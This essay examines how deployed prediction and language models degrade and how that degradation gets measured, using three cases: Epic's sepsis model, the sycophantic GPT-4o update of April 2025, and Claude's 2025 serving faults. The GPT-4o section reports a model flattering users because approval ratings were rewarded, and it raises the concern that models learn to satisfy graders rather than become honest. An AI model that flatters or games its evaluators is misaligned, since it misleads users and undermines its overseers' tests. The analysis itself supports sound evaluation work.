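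A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting slow changes. It adds up small excesses from day to day, so it can detect a rise from 9% to 11% that never crosses a daily limit. Its designers set the alarm level by choosing the average time between false alarms, which accounts for the repeated checks.

### Epic's revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. That was four months before the Michigan validation appeared, so the study can't have prompted the redesign. Epic released the new version in the second half of 2022.

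The redesign addressed several causes of the earlier failure. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and it used the same weights in every hospital. The second combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Epic also replaced its old label with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. Hospitals can train the new model on data from their own past patients, which should help with differences between hospitals. They can also retrain it when their patients change, within any limits set by US rules on updating medical AI.

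Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems, starting when each system switched to the new version. One of the four, Michigan Medicine, had turned its alerts back on at some point after the 2020 pause and relied on the original model until late 2024. The old model kept running in the background after the switch, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients.

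The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The researchers then set each threshold to catch 60% of cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. The results for the new version differed a good deal between systems:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
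|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would miss many of the cases it now catches with a threshold of 14. Even with local thresholds, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

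The 60% figure also somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases caught. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern US. The hospitals trained it on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and then ran it in shadow mode on 198,494 visits in 2024. The AUC was 0.89, and weekly checks over almost six months found no drift. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients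 to find one with sepsis. In Michigan, the original model required about the same number of evaluations per sepsis case found but caught 33% of cases, although the two studies defined sepsis differently and had different mixes of patients.

The new model also does much better on the test its predecessor failed. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, the AUC did not fall. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, still well above the 0.5 expected from chance. In an earlier validation in MetroHealth's emergency department, published in 2025, the new version had an AUC of 0.90 and the old one 0.77.

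This is good evidence that the structural change improved the predictions. Whether it saves lives is still unknown, because neither of the 2026 studies was designed to measure that. The effect of local training is also unclear, because all four systems studied by Wong, Currey and colleagues had tuned the model and nobody compared a tuned model with an untuned copy. In August 2025, about three years after the new version's release, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

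### When an alert changes the answer

All these accuracy figures depend on labels, which arrive late. Wong, Currey and colleagues, applying Sepsis-3, counted a patient as having a suspected infection only after a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Billing codes usually come after discharge, and a 30-day death rate takes a month. A control chart of alerts can show a change the same day, but a chart of correct alerts lags by days or weeks.

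Treatment causes a harder problem, because each case that nurses prevent after an alert makes the model appear less accurate. Suppose a model raises alerts for 200 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 50 of the 200 would develop sepsis, as would 25 of the other 800. The model has found 50 of the 75 cases, and a quarter of its alerts are right. If nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of the 50 cases, the hospital records 25 cases among patients with alerts and 25 among the rest. According to these records, the model has found only half the cases, and only one alert in eight is right.

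Ansari, Baur and Admon measured this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), using simulations in which the model's real accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the apparent positive predictive value was off by about 65%. A hospital that trusted this figure might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

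Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics to be safe. If the patient also has failing organs for some other reason, the case now meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct partly because it prompted the order. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found it reassuring that the rate of sepsis stayed level after the switch, but the old model's alerts could have prompted orders too. The extra sepsis labels might have shifted from patients flagged by the old model to patients flagged by the new one without changing the total, which would favour the new model in the comparison. The shadow test at Mass General Brigham doesn't have this weakness, because clinicians saw no scores, and its similar AUC suggests that the inflation was not large.

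### Remedies and their weaknesses

Hospitals can use surrogate labels, which are quicker or easier measurements that stand in for the true outcome. Antibiotic orders, for example, are available within hours, but the alerts themselves influence them. Billing codes change with payment rules. In the supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe how new US codes almost immediately led to roughly twice as many recorded cases of milder sepsis and almost three times as many severe ones. Computed definitions also give different counts for the same visits. At Mass General Brigham, Sepsis-3 identified 5,832 cases, a CDC definition 3,881 and one based on Medicare's rules 2,366.

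A hospital might instead watch death rates, the outcome patients care about most, but these depend on much more than the model. Deaths may stay level because staff ignore good alerts, or fall because a mild winter brought fewer infections. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced Epic's alerts. That study identified patients from billing codes, so if staff had begun to record more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen without any patient doing better.

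In a chart review, clinicians read patients' records and decide who really had sepsis. This is the accepted standard, but it is slow and expensive, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If 12% of alerts are right, a review of 200 alerts gives a 95% interval of roughly 7.5% to 16.5%. Missed cases are harder to count. In the Michigan validation, about 5% of patients without an alert had sepsis, so 200 of their charts would contain only about 11 cases. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* estimated that 6.7% of hospital patients had sepsis during the pandemic, with an interval from 5.0% to 9.0%. Sepsis is common enough for random samples to include cases, but much rarer failures need other methods of estimation. Chart review also can't show whether a treated patient would have had sepsis without the treatment.

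Hospitals can avoid that problem by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, as in an A/B test. These patients' doctors don't see the scores, so the alerts can't change the patients' outcomes. The ethical objection is that once staff rely on alerts, withholding one may delay a patient's treatment. Hospitals would therefore want to keep this group small. If Michigan Medicine had withheld 5% of its alerts during the validation period, the group would have included about 128 cases of sepsis, enough to measure a sensitivity of 33% to within about eight percentage points.

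Shadow running before launch avoids most of the ethical objection, but it can't detect drift that begins after launch. It is also harder to arrange when the new system replaces an existing one. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions in shadow, but the hospitals needed working alerts.

Ansari and colleagues propose a calculation that doesn't require withholding alerts. The hospital estimates the change in the overall sepsis rate caused by the alerts, divides it by the share of patients who had an alert, and subtracts the result from the observed positive predictive value. In the example with 1,000 patients, 20% had an alert, and the alerts lowered the sepsis rate by 2.5 percentage points. The correction is −2.5% divided by 20%, or −12.5%. Subtracting this from the observed 12.5% gives the true value, 25%.

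The arithmetic is easy, but the hospital first has to estimate how many cases the treatment prevented. It must do this from records in which sicker patients are more likely to get treatment, and it can't verify that it has allowed for every difference between treated and untreated patients. So far Ansari and colleagues have shown only in simulations that the correction works. The correction also assumes one prediction per patient or hospital stay, while Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

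## The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model, and the chatbot began to praise its users excessively. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter people, or agree with them, at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. As with the sepsis alerts, the system had influenced the evidence used to judge it. Users tended to approve of answers that flattered them, and OpenAI relied on their approval both to train the update and to decide whether to release it.

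### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for the next two days. Complaints came immediately. ChatGPT told one user who had jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

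By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying to keep the service stable. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

*OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier prompt told ChatGPT to try to match the user's "vibe" and tone. The later one told it to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the extracts are genuine, the earlier prompt may have made the flattery worse, although OpenAI traced it to training.

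The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already complained that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone gains in mathematics, science and coding. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison described the prompt change as a temporary fix, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions that the company also adjusted the prompt of the version that stayed in use.

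OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before April. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and would not have noticed a chatbot that was too agreeable.

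### What changed in training

OpenAI starts each update from a base model and first trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. How heavily OpenAI weights each signal shapes what the model learns.

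The April update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and described no experiment in which it removed one change and retrained the model. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The ratings may not have been entirely new, since OpenAI's first explanation presented them as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. OpenAI may instead have changed how it used them or how much they counted.

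### How approval can become a feedback loop

An invented example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. A user describes a bad plan for a café, and the model drafts two answers. The honest one points out that the rent is higher than the likely takings, and the flattering one calls the plan inspired. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main reward signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores:

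| Weight of users' ratings | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The ratings start with a weight of 20%, and two teams each propose a change that adds ten percentage points to that weight. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher with both. Training then makes similar flattering answers more likely in other conversations, including ones about medicines or marriages.

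After release, users rate answers from a model that already flatters them. When they compare two flattering answers, they may prefer the more effusive one. People who dislike the praise may leave or stop rating, so a larger share of the ratings comes from people who enjoy it. If developers train the next version on those ratings, it will flatter users even more, though no user asked for flattery.

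OpenAI interrupted the loop after one round, and some evidence suggests it would not have continued indefinitely. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest money, and let some of them consult a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. In a version prompted to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. People found that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

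The same researchers sent standard questions to 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's side, but models had not become more sycophantic since 2024, although one would expect them to if the loop were running unchecked across the industry.

In OpenAI's A/B test, users did prefer the flattering update. The two results may be compatible, because participants in the experiment judged whole conversations about decisions that researchers had set them, whereas ChatGPT's users often rate single answers about their own ideas. The update also made changes unrelated to flattery, and some users may have preferred it for those.

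### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on a prepared set of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, mainly to track its overall progress, but none of these evaluations or tests would have failed a model for praising an honest user's bad idea.

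Tests for sycophancy had existed for years. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces them back to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues then showed that five AI assistants adjusted their answers to match users' views and repeated users' mistakes. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed its own test in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that research part of its release process. The older tests might not have been enough, since a model can avoid repeating a user's opinions and still overpraise their business idea, such as a cereal café.

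The A/B test had a worse flaw, because flattery raised a model's scores. OpenAI tried several candidate models on a small share of users, who preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to return daily when they used it. The company judged candidates by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures had the same bias as the new training signal, so a larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

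Small A/B tests measure rare failures imprecisely. OpenAI acknowledges this limit for sensitive conversations in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). But flattery was common enough to measure, and OpenAI later measured it by grading a random sample of answers from the A/B tests of GPT-5, the next default model.

The people who tried the update by hand, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", came closest to catching the problem. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off and worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The warning may have been clearer than that, because three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI overruled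 the testers because users in the A/B test had liked the model.

### When testers' doubts should block a release

OpenAI promised to block future launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. Testers can notice faults that nobody has thought to measure, and delaying a personality change by a week usually does little harm. But the promise rests on one case, chosen because the testers turned out to be right. Judging the rule also requires knowing how often testers have disliked updates that then did no harm, and OpenAI's account doesn't include that figure.

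Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, ten of which would be harmful. Its testers object to eight of the harmful updates and 27 of the 90 harmless ones. If every objection blocks a release, the company stops 35 updates, only 23% of which are harmful. The rule is still worthwhile if releasing a harmful update does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a harmless one. Releasing a flattering chatbot to hundreds of millions of users probably meets that condition. The decision is harder when the blocked update would repair a security hole or stop dangerous medical advice, because the delay leaves people exposed to a known harm.

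A company can reduce false alarms by treating an objection as a reason to run another test. OpenAI's testers could have collected examples of what felt wrong, and graders could have compared a few hundred answers from HH and GG for unearned praise. Because GG was itself too flattering, OpenAI would also have needed an absolute limit on unearned praise. Otherwise each update could flatter slightly more than the one before and still pass.

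Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results of their experiment on chatbot advice. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82.3% also expected its advice to push people further in the direction they were already leaning, and on average it did the opposite. The survey questions had drawn attention to sycophancy, which may have exaggerated this error. Still, the researchers were much better at predicting how the chatbot would behave than how it would affect people's decisions. I would give more weight to a tester who reports that a model flatters users than to one who predicts how much harm the flattery will do.

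### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The main structural change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI scored the model's answers to typical conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. In offline tests, GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in the main model's answers than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paying users. The system card doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy remained.

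These figures also have a weakness similar to the April test's. If OpenAI judged GPT-5 with the kind of grader used to train it, part of the improvement could come from the model learning what the grader misses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned Goldman that a model told not to flatter might learn only to avoid flattery "when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the same long-term worry but accepts that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term.

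Independent measurements support part of OpenAI's result. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudoscientific ideas. Two research assistants graded the replies. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour, which included harmful advice and encouraging delusions as well as flattery. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely contradicted the user.

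The same study shows that an outside test can easily misjudge what ChatGPT's users see, and that even an accurate test may soon be out of date. Most researchers test models through the API, the interface that software developers use, because they can automate it. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated a test on the same API model two months later, the result reversed.

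OpenAI's later publications make it hard to follow the repair. Neither the GPT-5.1 addendum of November 2025 nor the safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives a sycophancy score. Both report results on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added emotional reliance to the standard tests. It overlaps with flattery, but a model can flatter someone's business plan without making that person emotionally dependent. Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 addendum gave "vanishingly little detail" about what its benchmarks tested. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 despite a slight decline on the offline test of emotional reliance, so a worse behaviour score does not automatically block a launch.

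### Sycophancy in 2026

A newer test, reported in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), had a simulated user press eight current models to agree with unsupported claims or give undeserved praise. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra failed in 27.4% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, the second-lowest rate the paper discusses, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 64.4%. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so these rates don't show how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. In 94% of the failures that the grader cited, the model gave way only after its first reply. A test that checks one answer to a fixed message, as OpenAI's offline test for GPT-5 appears to have done, could miss most of these failures.

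Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 to 1.83, then fell to 1.48.

The results also suggest that a quick change to the system prompt, like the one OpenAI made on that Sunday night, can substantially reduce failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a prompt telling GPT-6-Astra to put accuracy first, its failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. However, newer models may follow such instructions better than GPT-4o did, and the study did not compare the prompt with retraining. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

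The accuracy prompt also made the models worse at responding to users' feelings, which a test of flattery alone would have missed. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, GPT-6-Astra ignored, misrepresented or otherwise mishandled what users had shared about their feelings in 15.5% of cases, up from 0.9%. For Gemini, the rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A longer prompt that also asked for appropriate warmth largely avoided this problem and brought GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy down to 8.2%. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

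No training method has yet been shown to remove sycophancy reliably. Pulipaka and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic. They also advise against using their grader as a reward signal, because a model could learn to satisfy the grader's ten rules without becoming more honest.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and some users protested that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. The company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of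 the year.

User approval again influenced the model, this time through protests and business targets. When it announced GPT-4o's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from people who liked the model's warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now also choose a friendlier tone, which may suit people who want warmth without changing the default for everyone else. A warmer model is not necessarily more sycophantic, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum included no score that would distinguish warmth from sycophancy.

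OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. The company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said developers could still use it through the API. Some of its fans had already begun building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

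## Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025

A language model can start giving worse answers even if nobody has retrained it or edited its system prompt. In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers because of three faults in the servers and software that run the models. The models had not changed, so tests of the models alone could have missed all three faults.

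Claude comes in several sizes, from Haiku, the smallest, through Sonnet to Opus. People use it through Anthropic's own apps and API, or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began to complain in early August. The company opened an investigation late that month, when the complaints had become more frequent, and found three overlapping faults:

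| | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Corrupted output | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Symptom | Generally worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, errors in code | Likeliest next word sometimes lost |
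| Quick mitigation | None reported | Rollback, complete by 2 September | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |
| Lasting repair | Corrected routing, from 4 September | Release test for unexpected characters | Exact method of ranking words |

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. A routing error sent some short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and many more short requests went to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked on 31 August at 20 times its original level.

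Misrouting even 0.8% of requests could ruin the service for some people because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each, and 800 of the 100,000 requests are misrouted. If the errors fall at random, about 550 people get at least one affected answer, usually only one or two. If the routing is perfectly sticky, eight people get only affected answers and the other 992 get none. The real pattern was somewhere in between. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

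Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September. Undoing the load-balancing change would probably have brought the share of misrouted requests back to about 0.8% sooner, but the company did not immediately connect that change with the complaints. The correction reached Vertex AI by 16 September and Bedrock on 18 September, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*. Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

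### Corrupted output

On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its servers that use TPUs, chips designed by Google. A change meant to make the software faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The fault affected the two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. In an early notice, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the company said new server software had caused 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1, ending on 28 August, and announced a rollback for that model. The dates and models match, so this was probably the same fault. If so, Sonnet 4 users waited five days longer for the rollback than Opus users did.

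Software can easily spot stray Thai characters, and Anthropic added a test for them to its release process. The test would not catch a similar fault that inserted a wrong but ordinary English word.

### How Claude chooses the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random, choosing more likely tokens more often. To avoid nonsense, Claude's software first narrows the choice to the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Engineers call this top-p sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token.

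Sorting the tokens by probability is slow, partly because Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across dozens. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a faster operation that finds the k most likely tokens. It may make mistakes among the least likely of those k tokens, where they hardly matter.

The compiler fault sometimes made this operation drop the most likely token instead. Suppose Claude has written "The capital of France is", and the candidates are "Paris" at 97%, "a" at 2% and "Lyon" at 1%. If "Paris" is dropped, the software picks "a" two times in three and "Lyon" one time in three. Claude can still recover from "a" by writing "a city called Paris", but "Lyon" is already a wrong answer.

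### The workaround that hid the fault

In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude occasionally dropped the most likely token on TPUs when the temperature was zero, and they installed a workaround for that case. They later traced the problem to mixed numerical precision. Claude calculates its probabilities in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, but the part of the TPU that processes them is built for 32-bit numbers. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time and left others in 16 bits.

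Operations at different precisions can produce different results for which token is most likely. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, the first ranks higher in 32 bits. In the 16-bit format, both round to about 0.4004, so the tokens are tied and an operation that uses the rounded numbers may return the second. In Claude's case, such mismatches sometimes removed the most likely token altogether.

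By 11 August 2025 the engineers had a short piece of code that reproduced the mismatch. About two weeks later they released a rewrite of the token-selection software that corrected it. They removed the workaround in the same release because they believed they had fixed the cause.

But approximate top-k had a separate fault that sometimes made it return completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). No one knew the workaround had been hiding this fault, and removing the workaround exposed users to the errors.

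The engineers had correctly diagnosed the precision problem, but they wrongly assumed that it was the only reason for the missing tokens. Reproducing one cause can't rule out another. They could have released the precision fix first, left the workaround in place and counted how often it still had to restore a missing token. A count that stayed above zero would have shown that something else was wrong. A count of zero would have been weaker evidence, because the other fault was intermittent. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault depended on which operations ran before and after it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

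The rollback was also uneven. Engineers first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed the problem as resolved. Three days later, after user complaints consistent with the same fault, the company added Opus 3 to the affected models and rolled it back as well. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution, which was sensible because attempts to reproduce an intermittent fault can easily fail.

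To fix the problem permanently, Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation and ran some other steps at 32-bit precision. Engineers had chosen the approximate version because the exact one was too slow, but during the investigation they found that the exact one was no longer much slower. The change can slightly alter which tokens fall just inside the top-p threshold, so Anthropic warned that a few customers might need to adjust their settings. It also began working with the XLA team to fix the compiler.

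Roune, who led software development for an earlier generation of TPUs at Google, argues in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* that approximate top-k was new and had not been tested enough, even though XLA has the best test suite of any machine-learning compiler. He considers intermittent wrong results the worst kind of software fault because a system that produces them can pass its tests and keep doing damage unnoticed. He recommends tools that automatically turn one test into many by making it more complicated without changing the correct result.

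Such testing takes a lot of computing when faults are rare, because random inputs seldom trigger them. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes a method that chooses inputs using the program's structure, so the computing needed grows much more slowly as faults get rarer. Theorem Labs already knew which fault it was looking for, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the method finds unknown ones.

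### Why detection took weeks

Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then tried the change on a small group of users, but none of these steps caught the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, as in "a city called Paris", so a benchmark that grades only the final answer can miss a wrong token earlier in the response.

The evaluation scores also varied by chance. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. A daily score has to move by about 13.8 percentage points before the change can be treated as real. With 1,400 tasks, a change of 2.3 points is enough.

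At first, the routing error affected far too few requests for such a test to detect. Suppose a model normally solves half its tasks, and every misrouted attempt fails. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score falls by 0.4 points, and testers would need about 60,000 tasks to distinguish that from chance. They would need only 150 tasks if 16% were misrouted, because the score would fall by eight points. But 16% was the rate for a single hour, and many misrouted answers were presumably still correct.

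Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Nvidia's graphics chips and Amazon's Trainium chips, and each needs its own software adjustments. The corrupted output and the compiler fault occurred only on TPUs and did not affect the cloud services. One customer could therefore see Thai characters, another could get code with omissions or careless mistakes, and a third could find nothing wrong with the same model. Willison remarked that reports of a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. That gives a company some reason to wait for more evidence, but in this case waiting prolonged the harm.

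Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers often could not look at the exchange that had gone wrong, so they had trouble reproducing the fault. Relying on submitted conversations protects other users' privacy, but people are more likely to report an obvious fault, such as an unexpected Thai greeting, than slightly worse advice.

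These rules don't account for the whole delay. Records of which server handled each request, and how long the request was, could have revealed the routing error without including any of the conversation. Software can also count unexpected characters without showing the text to anyone.

### Testing the production system

Anthropic promised evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its software, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, the servers that answer real users. A model tested on a correctly configured server will pass even if the router is sending customers' requests to a misconfigured one. A test request that takes the same route as a customer's can expose the error, and it contains no private information because the company wrote it. Todd Underwood, who later became Anthropic's head of reliability, said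 in a talk that model quality is "the only good end to end metric" of whether a system is working. Anthropic also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening users' privacy.

The next big test of these promises came in spring 2026, when users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

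- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier decisions. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.
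- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

In 2026, Anthropic immediately confirmed that the API and the software running the models were unaffected. This may reflect the testing it had promised in 2025, although the company doesn't say so. Little else had improved. Neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and users' reports again led engineers to them. The 2025 faults had lasted 30, eight and up to 18 days on Anthropic's own service, and the 2026 problems lasted 34, 15 and four. Slow detection doesn't fully explain the 34 days, since Anthropic had made that change deliberately and told users about it.

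An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the forgetting bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

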